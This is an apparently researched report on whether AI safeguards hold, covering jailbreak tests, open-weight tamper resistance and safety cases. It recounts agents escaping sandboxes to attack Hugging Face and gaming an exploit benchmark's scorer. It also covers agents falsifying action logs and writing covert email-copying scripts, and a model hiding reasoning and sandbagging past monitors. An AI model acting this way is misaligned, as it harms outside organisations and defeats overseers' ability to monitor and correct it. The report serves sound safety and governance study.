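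A negative result from four teams doesn't establish that the safeguards hold, because OpenAI's own search found new jailbreaks that produced help with exploiting software flaws. The automated attackers used in that search could read Astra's written reasoning and the safeguards' internal rules. OpenAI then added protections against these jailbreaks. One part of the search used about 200,000 hours of chip time, equivalent to running a single chip for almost 23 years. OpenAI considers it likely that universal jailbreaks exist for any model of this type, and it aims to make finding them take considerable time and effort.

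SecureBio, which works on preventing biological threats, tested how well Astra's safeguards distinguish harmful biology requests from harmless ones. The safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought they should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. They also blocked 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%, so part of the improvement came from stricter blocking that also affects legitimate researchers.

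In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI says it is less concerned about a single answer getting past one layer of safeguards, because making a weapon takes many steps and frequent refusals or a ban would wear the attacker down. This argument is reasonable for ordinary failures but fails for a universal jailbreak, which lets the attacker use the same method for every question.

The Astra card also reports results on OpenAI's fixed set of jailbreaks for high-risk biology. GPT-5.6 Sol resisted only 5.8% of these attacks, while Astra resisted 97.3%. Yet FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Sol. Most likely, OpenAI's test measured the model's own refusals, while FAR.AI attacked the whole product with its filters switched on. If so, the software around the model provided most of Sol's protection, and a thief who stole the weights would face very little of that protection.

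### Jailbreaks that are not universal

Most of these tests look for universal jailbreaks, but narrower ones can also do damage. AI Frontiers reports that the US government shut off access to Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch because of an alleged jailbreak that worked only for certain cyber tasks. The government found the remaining risk too high even though Fable 5, the other model that FAR.AI failed to break, had as good a record on universal jailbreaks as any model.

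Anthropic acknowledges that developers and governments have no agreed scale for rating how serious a jailbreak is. It has proposed one and invited security researchers to report cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Without such a scale, a regulator can't easily tell a trivial failure from one that justifies withdrawing a model.

### Open-weight models

AISI's testers broke open-weight systems about as quickly as they broke the worst-defended closed ones. Davies estimates that open-weight models are 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

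AISI has seen much less progress in safeguarding open-weight models than closed ones, even in academic research. When attackers can fine-tune a model, a better measure of protection is how much further training they need to restore a dangerous ability. The time an expert needs to find a jailbreak is a poor measure in that case. Developers have mainly tried to increase the amount of training needed by keeping the knowledge out of the model and by making the model resist being changed.

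### Filtering the training data

For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch to compare training on filtered and unfiltered data. Their filter first ran a fast search for documents containing suspicious terms, then used a classifier to examine those documents more closely. This saves computation because the slower classifier reads only a small part of a very large collection.

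The filtered models showed no loss of ability in unrelated subjects. Their resistance to retraining over 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens was more than ten times better than that of existing post-training methods.

That retraining would take about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations, at six operations per parameter per token, which one high-end AI chip could perform in less than a day. The same chip would need roughly a month for a model a hundred times larger, so the need for computing power would not stop a determined group. Finding several hundred million tokens of relevant text and knowing which of it to trust would probably be harder, especially for a beginner.

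Users can also supply the missing material, and an agent with a search tool might fetch it for someone who doesn't know where to look. The filter protects best against people who don't know what is missing and have no tool to find it.

The usefulness of filtering training data also depends on the type of danger. Building a pathogen requires specialised facts that a filter can identify and remove, but finding flaws in software requires general programming skill, which developers want their models to have. Removing enough code to stop a model from finding those flaws would ruin it as a programming assistant. Filtering to prevent persuasion presents much the same problem.

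The result also may not hold for much larger models. A stronger model might work out a missing fact from related material that the filter left in. AISI calls the early evidence on removing harmful data encouraging in principle, but says it is still unclear how precise and effective this can be in practice. Developers also have to decide on filtering before they train a model, so they can't apply it to the open-weight models that people already have.

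### Tamper-resistant training

Developers can also try to make a finished model hard to retrain. In tamper-resistant training, they fine-tune a copy of the model on harmful examples, as an attacker would, see how quickly the dangerous behaviour returns, and adjust the original so that the same fine-tuning would have less effect. They repeat this many times while also training the model to keep its useful abilities.

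Developers could apply this to a model they have already trained, at a fraction of the cost of starting again. So far, however, safety methods applied after pre-training have struggled to withstand more than a few dozen steps of hostile fine-tuning, according to O'Brien and colleagues. Steps vary in size, so the comparison with 10,000 steps is inexact, but the difference is very large.

A plausible reason for the gap is that tamper-resistant training leaves the knowledge in the weights and makes it harder to reach. An attacker then only has to find an attack the developer didn't train against, for example by changing the examples, the learning rate or the number of steps. A filtered model has to learn the material from scratch, whichever attack is used.

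Tamper resistance also doesn't stop a user from jailbreaking the model with prompts, because prompting doesn't change the weights. A developer publishing a fairly capable model could combine both methods with refusal training, but all three together still wouldn't stop someone who supplies the missing documents and fine-tunes away the refusals.

### A lead of about four months

Weak safeguards on open-weight models matter more the closer their capabilities come to those of the best closed models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the most capable open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025. The gap is longer for cyber capabilities. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported in October 2026 that the best open-weight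 model at cyber tasks, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, performed about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

Suppose a company releases a closed model in January that could guide a beginner through making a pathogen, and its classifiers stop every attack. If open-weight models trail by the average of four months, anyone can download a comparable model in May and run it without classifiers. The closed model's classifiers would then have delayed an attacker by four months. They would still protect people who use the closed product from careless or accidental harm, but an attacker willing to wait would have no reason to defeat them.

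The true delay could be longer, because Epoch AI's main estimate covers general ability, and a model with good average scores might still be poor at biology, particularly if its developer filtered the training data. It could also be shorter. If a competitor's closed model matched the January model in February but was protected as badly as Grok 4.5, the attacker would have to wait only one month. Safeguards therefore protect the public only while every model with a given ability has them.

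AISI still thinks the delay is worth having. It uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between defenders learning of a capability and attackers being able to use it, when hospitals, software companies and governments can prepare. Four months is long enough to repair many software flaws but far too short to extend DNA screening to every supplier.

### Which attackers the safeguards stop

The engineering view has good support in the case of an amateur who uses one well-defended product. Experts needed hours to break the better systems, and a beginner would probably take much longer. An amateur on a live service also risks losing their account while experimenting. But the same person can try several products, and FAR.AI's results suggest that a search costing less than $60 would have broken one of the leading models in July 2026.

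Skilled individuals and small groups can probably defeat any current safeguard if they have enough time. Layering safeguards still helps, because attacks take more effort and the provider has more chances to notice them. How much it helps depends on how quickly the provider finds and blocks each new jailbreak.

When planning for attacks by a well-funded organisation, it is safer to assume that no safeguard is fully robust. The Code of Practice's rules on model theft refer to a group of ten experts. Working full-time for three months, ten people would put in about 5,200 hours, more than 700 times as long as AISI's expert needed. No published test has involved nearly that much effort by human attackers, although OpenAI's automated search shows that a provider can do some of this work with computers. A provider therefore could not support a claim that its classifiers would resist such a group.

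People who want guarantees are right to criticize testing, since GPT-5.6 Sol passed a large test and still had a universal jailbreak. But they can't yet offer a general-purpose model that does better, so these results are no reason for a provider to drop its layered safeguards while it waits for a proof.

The case for protection outside the model is strongest when attackers use open-weight models. Filtering the training data can hold back a beginner who wants biological knowledge, and developers who publish weights have good reason to do it. But filtering offers little protection against someone who already has the right documents, and less against a hacker, who needs a model that writes good code. The remaining defences against those people are the ones that work whichever model the attacker uses, such as screening DNA orders and fixing vulnerable software.

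## Whether safeguards hold when the model itself causes the danger

Identity checks and account bans do nothing when the danger is loss of control rather than misuse. The safeguards then have to withstand the model itself, which may already be running inside the company's network, in thousands of copies that work continuously for days.

Safeguards against the model itself are also harder to test. A company can pay people to attack its filters, but it can't easily find out whether a model would get round its controls unprompted. Testers have to set up a situation where it might, and the model may recognise the test and behave better than usual. Testers can instead tell the model to attack its controls, but that only shows whether it is able to get round them, not whether it would try without being told to.

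In July 2026, OpenAI failed to constrain some of its agents for almost two weeks, although it could still stop them once it noticed.

### What OpenAI relied on

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can exploit software flaws. OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that block cyberattacks in its products and relied on containment instead. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) explains that each agent ran in a sandbox with no direct internet access and could install software only from an internal package service. The sandboxes were also meant to isolate the agents from one another.

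A security tool watched the research network for suspicious activity. OpenAI also had monitors that read models' written reasoning, but had used them mainly on the coding agents its staff used and much less on research like this.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The first warning signs came two months before the attack. In May, agents in training began leaving notes for one another on the package service, and by 26 May some had reached the internet without permission. An internal team noticed around that time. On 26 June, agents gained administrator rights over the service. The security tool raised an alarm the next day, and staff traced the activity to ExploitGym but decided the test could continue.

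On 4 July the agents' traffic crashed the service. OpenAI then discovered the intrusion, removed the agents' access, fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed cyber testing on 7 July. The leaders responsible for incident response still didn't realise how much the agents were communicating.

Agents reached the internet again on 8 July and set up a new message board that day. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated what followed with help from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July, and that about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so only a small fraction were involved.

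Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of the workers that process datasets in Hugging Face's production system. They also took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. Starting from a single worker, they gained administrative access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours.

Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July and announced on the 16th that it had been attacked. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, an alarm led OpenAI's staff to discover that agents had separately broken into the company's own infrastructure. While investigating, they found Hugging Face credentials, two of which Hugging Face had already replaced because of the attack. OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July that its models were probably responsible, and told the public on the 21st.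 By 25 July, it had stopped all training and use of the research model that did most of the damage.

Most of the agents on the message board had stopped running early on 12 July. METR doesn't know why, and neither account credits an OpenAI safeguard with ending the attack.

### Why the agents attacked

ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, some of which are probably impossible. The unsolved tasks make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI also found that it had accidentally rewarded similar behaviour in training. When a task was broken, some agents succeeded by escaping the intended set-up, and this became more common as training continued.

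OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find the test's solutions. METR concludes that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring program worked so that they could fool it. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce correct answers, but they expected the program to check their records and reject answers obtained improperly. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check.

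Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Among 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours beforehand, over 90% joined in. METR searched about 1,300 transcripts and found at most six agents that considered alerting a person, but none of them did so.

METR's percentages are rough. Three investigators had six days at OpenAI and far more text than they could read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of it. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on that model, and METR could not rule out that Sol's analysis was misleading. People investigating a misbehaving model may have to depend on a model with the same faults.

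### Other incidents up to November

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models reached the internet during cybersecurity tests and gained unauthorised access to real organisations. TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed*, by a manager at the security company Forescout, distinguishes attacks on containment from cases in which testers told models they were in a simulation but configuration errors left a route to the internet open. Miner (2026), in *“The AI Escaped” Is Four Different Stories*, puts Anthropic's incidents in the second group. The incidents show that a model may also mistake the real world for a test and attack real targets.

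In August, AISI reported that agents had taken unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs (about 8%), according to Cross (2026) in *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026*. If each run had the same independent risk, a laboratory that carried out 50 runs would have almost a 99% chance of at least one such action.

AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* describes an experiment that went wrong in a similar way. The research company Trajectory Labs asked agents for the official answers to mathematics problems that didn't exist, and told them never to give up. On 20 October, about 40 agents began probing the real website of Epoch AI, which runs the mathematics test. When the researchers moved the experiment to a copy of the site, some agents recognised the copy and returned to the original.

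Epoch AI gave the agents a way to write to its staff. In three hours they sent 487 messages, but they also tried more than 200 times to reach private test records. Trajectory Labs identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI could not confirm this.

Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that OpenAI disclosed a milder case on 18 November. An agent wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them. OpenAI thinks the cause may be training meant to help models resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. If so, one safeguard helped cause the kind of behaviour that other safeguards have to stop.

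IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* attributes other failures that month, at Microsoft, the US Federal Aviation Administration and JPMorgan Chase, to ordinary technical faults, although some people blamed AI.

### Reading a model's reasoning

Many advanced models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they act. A second model can read it and alert staff if it contains a plan to cheat or break into something. Such monitoring would have been useful in July, because the agents wrote openly about fooling the scoring program.

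The record of what an agent did may be less trustworthy. METR found that agents had falsified parts of this record in about 7% of the transcripts, mostly in small and obvious trials. They showed little tendency to falsify their reasoning. OpenAI maintains that none of the attempts it saw affected the logs its monitors read. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding, since METR got its transcripts from OpenAI.

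OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI reached this conclusion after the breach, when it knew what to look for, and METR's investigation did not cover how well safeguards worked. An alarm is also useless if staff let the test continue, as they did in June. Under OpenAI's new rules, staff should pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alarm is false.

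Chain-of-thought monitoring works only if models write down the reasoning that leads to their actions. Gizmodo reports that a 2025 paper co-written by several OpenAI researchers called the method valuable but "fragile". OpenAI later took some reassurance from tests in which reasoning models struggled to control their chains of thought.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, acknowledges that the model can control its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information. Forkast reports control scores of 16.1% for Sol and 60.9% for Astra. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and could sometimes get sabotage past the monitors.

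OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages in innocent-looking reasoning, so it thinks the risk may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. Presumably this is because a model working out a long, difficult attack would still have to write much of it down. These results come mainly from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to evade monitoring, so they don't show that it does so in ordinary use. But they mean that a chain of thought that shows no misbehaviour is weaker evidence of good behaviour than it was with Sol.

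### What OpenAI proposes besides monitoring

OpenAI calls alignment, meaning training a model to behave as intended, its main protection against misbehaviour. It adds monitoring as an extra layer, which it has extended from its own staff to customers who use Astra with tools. A new model must pass alignment tests before staff can use it widely. OpenAI wants auditing methods that don't rely on the chain of thought, but has not yet shown that any can replace it.

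For containment, OpenAI is adding a second, independent layer of network isolation for high-risk work, along with decoys that raise an alarm when an agent touches them. It is also developing tools that use its models to look for weaknesses in its research systems.

### Good behaviour in tests

After the attack, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorised target. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, while Astra did so in none. In a separate simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, monitors flagged serious misbehaviour about half as often for Astra as for Sol.

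This is a large improvement, but a clean result doesn't rule out a small failure rate. Among 20,000 agents, a 1% rate would mean 200 failures. After a few agents set up a message board in July, hundreds of others joined them.

Astra may also have recognised some of the tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that finding no failures does not show that the model is reliable in other settings. OpenAI looks for "metagaming", in which a model reasons about how someone will grade, reward or monitor it. The more serious form is "oversight gaming", in which the model acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the test. OpenAI can count only the cases that appear in the chain of thought. Because Astra reveals less there, a low count could mean either that it games tests less or that it writes about doing so less.

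### Poor configuration or safeguards falling behind

On one reading, these incidents came from mistakes that companies can fix. Anthropic's test environments had open routes to the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises that OpenAI failed to act on several warnings. The models in July also lacked safeguards that the customer versions have. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in its products could make attacks on outside systems over 100 times less likely.

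If this reading is right, incidents should become rarer as companies fix their test environments, even while models improve. New incidents should mostly involve familiar mistakes, and monitors should catch them early.

The other reading is that models are getting better at defeating safeguards faster than developers are improving them. If so, carefully configured environments will fail too, the damage will grow, and monitors will miss more with each new model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in September that a similar swarm of agents could be capable of taking over the internet within 6 to 12 months, IBTimes UK reports. One of the July attack's investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that it was a major warning shot and might be the last.

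The first reading explains Anthropic's incidents well, and why OpenAI took so long to notice the attack. It doesn't explain why agents got back on the internet two days after OpenAI repaired its package service, partly by exploiting previously unknown flaws. Another model got limited internet access in September, after OpenAI had begun tightening its controls. Companies can fix each flaw they find, but they will keep making mistakes, and more capable agents will find the remaining flaws faster. The second reading therefore fits the evidence on containment better.

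Training gives more support to the first reading, because Astra did much better than Sol in OpenAI's tests. But that progress may not carry over to later models, as OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it didn't reliably stay within its authorisation. The incidents disclosed since October don't show that the damage is growing, but two cases over a few weeks are too few to establish a trend, and companies may not notice or disclose every incident.

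The July attack also shows why layers need to be independent. The barriers separating the agents from the internet and from each other both depended on the package service, so weaknesses in that service undermined both. Defences outside OpenAI mattered too, since Hugging Face cut the agents off a week before the company realised they were its own.

According to The Decoder, METR has called for independent investigations into whether particular training runs caused such behaviour and whether a developer's planned fixes would reliably address the cause. METR's own investigation of the July attack covered neither question. Outsiders therefore can't yet tell whether OpenAI has removed the cause or the behaviour just hasn't returned on the same scale.

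## What evidence would show that a safeguard works

A provider can offer five main kinds of evidence that a safeguard works. From weakest to strongest, they are a description of how it works, a benchmark score, tests by attackers who adapt to it, a controlled trial of how much harm people could do, and data from real use. The later kinds come closer to measuring how much harm the safeguard prevents, which is what a regulator wants to know. They also take longer and cost more, and a careless trial can be weaker evidence than a good attack test.

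### Descriptions

A description of a safeguard lets an expert look for gaps. If a provider says its classifier reads only the model's answers, the expert can predict that coded answers might get through. But even an accurate description doesn't show that the safeguard works. OpenAI could truthfully have written in June 2026 that its test sandboxes had no direct internet access, but its agents still got out through the package service.

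### Benchmark scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method. Safety benchmarks mostly contain harmful requests, or situations where a model might misbehave. They are fairly cheap, and anyone can run the same one on several models.

A bad benchmark score is more informative than a good one, because a model may pass only because its developer had already seen the questions. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025) notes that many models fail more than 10% of the time on AI Luminate, a benchmark that covers 12 kinds of hazard. A model that fails this often on prepared questions is unlikely to resist a person who keeps trying to get around its safeguards.

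Vanschoren's study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre is mainly about using benchmarks to decide which models carry systemic risk, but the problems it describes also affect tests of safeguards. The study doesn't represent the Commission's position. One survey found 144 sets of safety tests. Many are very narrow, and many use questions written by AI models, which can make the results unreliable. Tests for cyber offence are fairly mature, but those for manipulation and loss of control are at an early stage, so two of the Code's four compulsory risks have little coverage.

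Developers can also train a model on published questions, which is why AI Luminate keeps some of its prompts private. As models improve, fixed questions become easy. Vanschoren suggests reviewing safety benchmarks about every six months and combining them with other methods, including attacks by human experts.

### The EuroSafeAI index

Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, tried to fix some of these problems. Their index draws 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks and sorts them under the Code's four compulsory risks. They tested 18 models.

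Each model first answers the original item, but this answer doesn't count towards the final score because the model may have seen the item in training. It then answers four variations: a paraphrase, a change between formal and casual language, a different framing, and a follow-up that asks it to reconsider. Finally, the item appears inside an invented workplace scenario with instructions, documents and some pressure to complete the task. Fixed rules or two AI models grade the responses from 0 to 100, where higher is safer.

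The index reports two scores: an average across these versions, and a worst case that counts only the lowest score for each item. The table shows seven of the 18 models.

| Model | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90 | 73 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84 | 65 |
| Grok 4.5 | 77 | 59 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72 | 50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72 | 36 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 60 | 31 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 45 | 16 |

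Across all 18 models, the worst-case score is about 15 to 37 points below the average. Gemma and Llama 3.1 have the same average, but Llama does much worse when only its weakest response to each item counts. The worst-case score is more useful for someone worried about attackers, since an attacker can rephrase a request until something works.

Part of the drop comes from requiring a model to pass all five versions of an item. If a model failed each version independently 10% of the time, its average score would be 90, but it would pass all five only 59% of the time. Claude Haiku's worst-case score of 73 is higher than 59, which suggests that its failures are concentrated on certain items.

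The index also lets users mark a model down for being capable. If s is the safety score and c is a separate capability score, the combined score is

s¹⁻ʷ(100 − c)ʷ

where the user chooses a weight w between 0 and 1. A model with a safety score of 80 and a capability score of 50 gets 80 when w is 0, 63 when w is 0.5 and 50 when w is 1. There are good reasons to worry more about capable models, but the right weight is a matter of judgement, and changing it can reorder the ranking.

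Rewriting the items can also change which harm they test. A person compared 96 rewritten items with the originals and found that 83% still tested the same harm, but only half of the 16 manipulation items with changed wording or tone did. Emmerson and colleagues don't claim that the index measures systemic risk completely or shows legal compliance. Users may miss this, because only 10 of the 21 people who tried the dashboard were confident that they understood what a score does not represent.

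The biggest limitation is that the index uses variations prepared in advance, so it doesn't search for a weakness after a refusal. In the worst case, GPT-5.6 Sol is only six points ahead of Grok 4.5, but FAR.AI estimates that a universal jailbreak would cost over 240 times as much to find for Sol as for Grok. The two projects measure different things, so their results needn't match, but a regulator who looked only at the index would miss most of the difference between these products' safeguards.

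### What 10,000 clean trials prove

Suppose a safeguard fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

When p is small, the solution is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and 3/n is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate.

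After 10,000 trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.03%, so the safeguard might still fail 300 times in a million attempts. A tester would need three million trials without a failure to lower the bound to one in a million. A single failure in n trials raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

Even these figures are often too optimistic, because test prompts are rarely independent. A tester might produce 10,000 prompts by writing 200 variations of each of 50 known jailbreaks. If the variations of one jailbreak tend to succeed or fail together, the test is closer to 50 trials than to 10,000, and the bound is about 6%.

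### Attackers who adapt

An adaptive attacker violates the independence assumption more seriously, because they change methods after a failure and repeat a method that succeeds. A safeguard might stop 9,999 of 10,000 different attacks, but once someone finds the remaining attack, that attack will work nearly every time. The failure rate depends on who is attacking and what they have learned, so no single value of p describes the safeguard.

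The effort needed for the first success is a better measure. The rule of three works here too, if testers find jailbreaks at a constant rate. After T hours of searching without success, we can be 95% confident that the average search takes at least T/3 hours. Anthropic's testers found no universal jailbreak for the second version of its classifiers in about 1,736 hours, so the average search probably takes at least about 580 hours. Needing that much time would stop most individuals, but 100 people who each searched for 58 hours might find about ten jailbreaks between them.

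The assumption of a constant rate is doubtful, because the total combines hours from people with very different skills and the rate may jump when someone publishes a new technique or automates the search. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, adds that the result depends on the testers' creativity, and that real users may send the model quite different inputs from the testers'.

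### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Attack tests measure how hard it is to get a dangerous answer, but the answer may not help anyone do harm. A randomised trial can test more directly whether a model gives such help, by randomly assigning who may use it.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports such a trial, run between June and August 2025. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates with very little laboratory experience. One group of 76 could use the internet, and the other 77 could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety classifiers switched off.

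Over 39 four-hour sessions, participants worked alone in a real laboratory on tasks similar to those needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence. Three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus of a kind researchers use to carry genes. Participants received safety training, but nobody showed them how to do the tasks, and they had to choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

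Four people with access to the models (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five people without access (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so access might have reduced the success rate by about three-quarters or made success more than two and a half times as likely.

Other results suggested more benefit from the models. In the group with models, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% in the other group, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The group with models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Combining all the tasks, the researchers estimated that models make success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They added this analysis afterwards because so few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

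These models probably helped beginners a little, but the trial was too small to show how much. By the usual sample-size formula, researchers would need about 320 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%. The whole trial would then need four times as many people as took part, each spending eight weeks in a laboratory.

Hong and colleagues' trial is still useful because it shows how far a good written answer can be from a laboratory result. The AI Security Institute had found that models greatly improved a novice's odds of writing a feasible protocol. But in the trial, the models often recommended wrong DNA sequences and materials, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. Newer models may make fewer of these mistakes, so the result can't support a claim that a model released in late 2026 is harmless.

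The trial also doesn't test a safeguard. To do that, researchers would need to add a third group that uses the same models with classifiers on, preferably after learning known jailbreaks. Comparing the groups could show a benefit from the classifiers only if the models helped people by a measurable amount without them.

### Data from real use

Once a model is released, people who want to defeat its safeguards may use methods that testers did not think of. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires signatories to keep collecting information after release. Its examples include paying people to report flaws and searching public forums and known malware for signs of misuse.

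Signatories must also give a sufficient number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is no more dangerous than one that has already passed. Comparing the two versions shows how much the safeguards contribute. Signatories can't retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

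The main weakness of these data is that a provider counts only the attacks it notices, so any jailbreak its classifier misses is left out of the statistics. Comparing two separate ways of finding jailbreaks can give a rough estimate of how many remain unknown. Suppose account reviews find 40 and a bounty programme finds 30, with 12 on both lists. The bounty programme found 12 of the reviewers' 40, or 30%. If it also found 30% of all jailbreaks, there are about 100 in total, and 42 are still unknown. Ecologists estimate fish populations in much the same way. The estimate is too low if both methods tend to find the jailbreaks that are easiest to detect.

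Real use also provides little evidence about very rare disasters. By the rule of three, three years without an epidemic caused by AI-assisted terrorists would be compatible with a rate of one a year. The reasons for believing the rate is lower come from knowledge about terrorists and laboratories rather than from those three years.

### The Code's standards for evaluations

Appendix 3 of the Code requires a provider's main evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility.

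Internal validity means that a result is accurate for the setting where the test took place. A provider can support it with large samples, repeated runs and checks that the test questions weren't in the training data. Hong and colleagues' trial has good internal validity because they assigned people at random, registered their plan in advance and had assessors judge the work without knowing who had used a model.

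External validity means the result is a good guide to what happens outside the test. The Code suggests documenting how the test differs from the real world. The trial is weaker here because students in a supervised laboratory may behave differently from a determined attacker with more time. A model that recognises tests and behaves better in them also undermines external validity, and the Code requires providers to minimise this risk.

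Reproducibility means that other people get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions. The EuroSafeAI index is relatively easy to reproduce because its data and code are public. Attack tests are harder to reproduce because an expert can't discover the same jailbreak twice, and publishing it would help criminals. The Code lets providers show reproducibility by giving test materials securely to the AI Office.

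The more the decision to release a model depends on its safeguards, the more thorough the tests of those safeguards must be. Providers have to consider whether each safeguard works as planned, whether anyone has got round it, and how likely it is to become less effective. The Code suggests that 20 business days is enough for most evaluations. One tester working eight-hour days would spend 160 hours in that time, and finding nothing would support only the claim that a way round the safeguard takes at least about 53 hours to find on average. The number of testers therefore matters a great deal, but the Code requires only "adequate staffing".

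The Code also requires independent outside evaluators, with an exception for providers that search early and can't find qualified ones. Their only obligation then is to allow for the extra uncertainty when they decide whether the risk is acceptable. This is a significant gap because outside tests matter most when the provider wants to release the model.

### How a safety case connects the evidence

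A regulator still has to use results such as 580 hours, or a ratio of 1.42, to make a decision about risk. Safety cases exist for this purpose. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines them as applying to a system in a given context, so a case for one use doesn't automatically cover another.

Shah and colleagues distinguish two kinds of safety case for misuse. In an inability case, the developer argues that the model couldn't give serious help with misuse even without safeguards. This case is simpler, but it fails once the model becomes capable enough to give that help. In a control case, the developer accepts that the model is dangerous and argues that the safeguards keep the risk low.

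The AI Security Institute's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* gives a five-step plan for collecting evidence that a safeguard works. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) applies the plan to an imaginary AI assistant. It first defines the attacker and the route to harm, then describes the safeguards. Next, testers try to get answers to a representative set of harmful requests, and the developer records how many answers each tester gets for each hour of effort.

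Some safeguards, such as account bans, need separate tests. Banning testers' accounts would leave them less time to look for jailbreaks, so the main test instead adds time to their score for each ban they would have received. A second team measures how long it takes to get a new account.

The developer then puts these figures into what Clymer and colleagues call an uplift model, which compares the expected harm without the assistant to the expected harm with the assistant and its safeguards in place. The difference must stay below a threshold set in advance.

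### Example: a safety case for a biology classifier

The following case uses invented numbers and a much simpler uplift model. The provider keeps the weights on its own servers and relies on one classifier.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | Over the next year, the model adds no more than 0.01 successful biological attacks by novices, or one per century |
| Attacker | A person with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, who spends more than two weeks on the attempt |
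| Evidence | Ten experts each searched for a universal jailbreak for 60 hours and found none |
| Assumptions | 100 such people try each year; each gives up on jailbreaking after 20 hours; they are no better at it than the experts; customers get the same classifier that the experts attacked |
| Finding that would overturn the case | A universal jailbreak that stays usable for more than four days |

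The experts searched for 600 hours in total, so finding a jailbreak takes at least 200 hours on average. A person who gives up after 20 hours therefore has at most about a 10% chance of finding one.

Suppose one attempt in 10,000 succeeds without the model and one in 1,000 succeeds with its full help. With 100 attempts a year, we would expect 0.01 successful attacks a year without the model and 0.1 with it, so a model with no safeguard adds 0.09. If the classifier lets only 10% of people get that help, the model adds 0.009, just below the limit.

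If someone posts a universal jailbreak online, anyone can get full help until the provider fixes it. Each day adds about 0.00022 attacks to the expected total. The safety case's remaining margin is only 0.001, which would be used up in four and a half days. Clymer and colleagues use one month as a placeholder for the response time, which would be far too slow in this example. Even four days may be too long, because people can save the answers they get and use them after the fix.

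The estimate of how many people will attempt a biological attack is weaker evidence than the number of hours, because no attack test can measure it. The claim assumes 100 attempts and would be false at 120. Clymer and colleagues would survey experts for such figures and choose cautious values. A real provider would also need a much larger safety margin.

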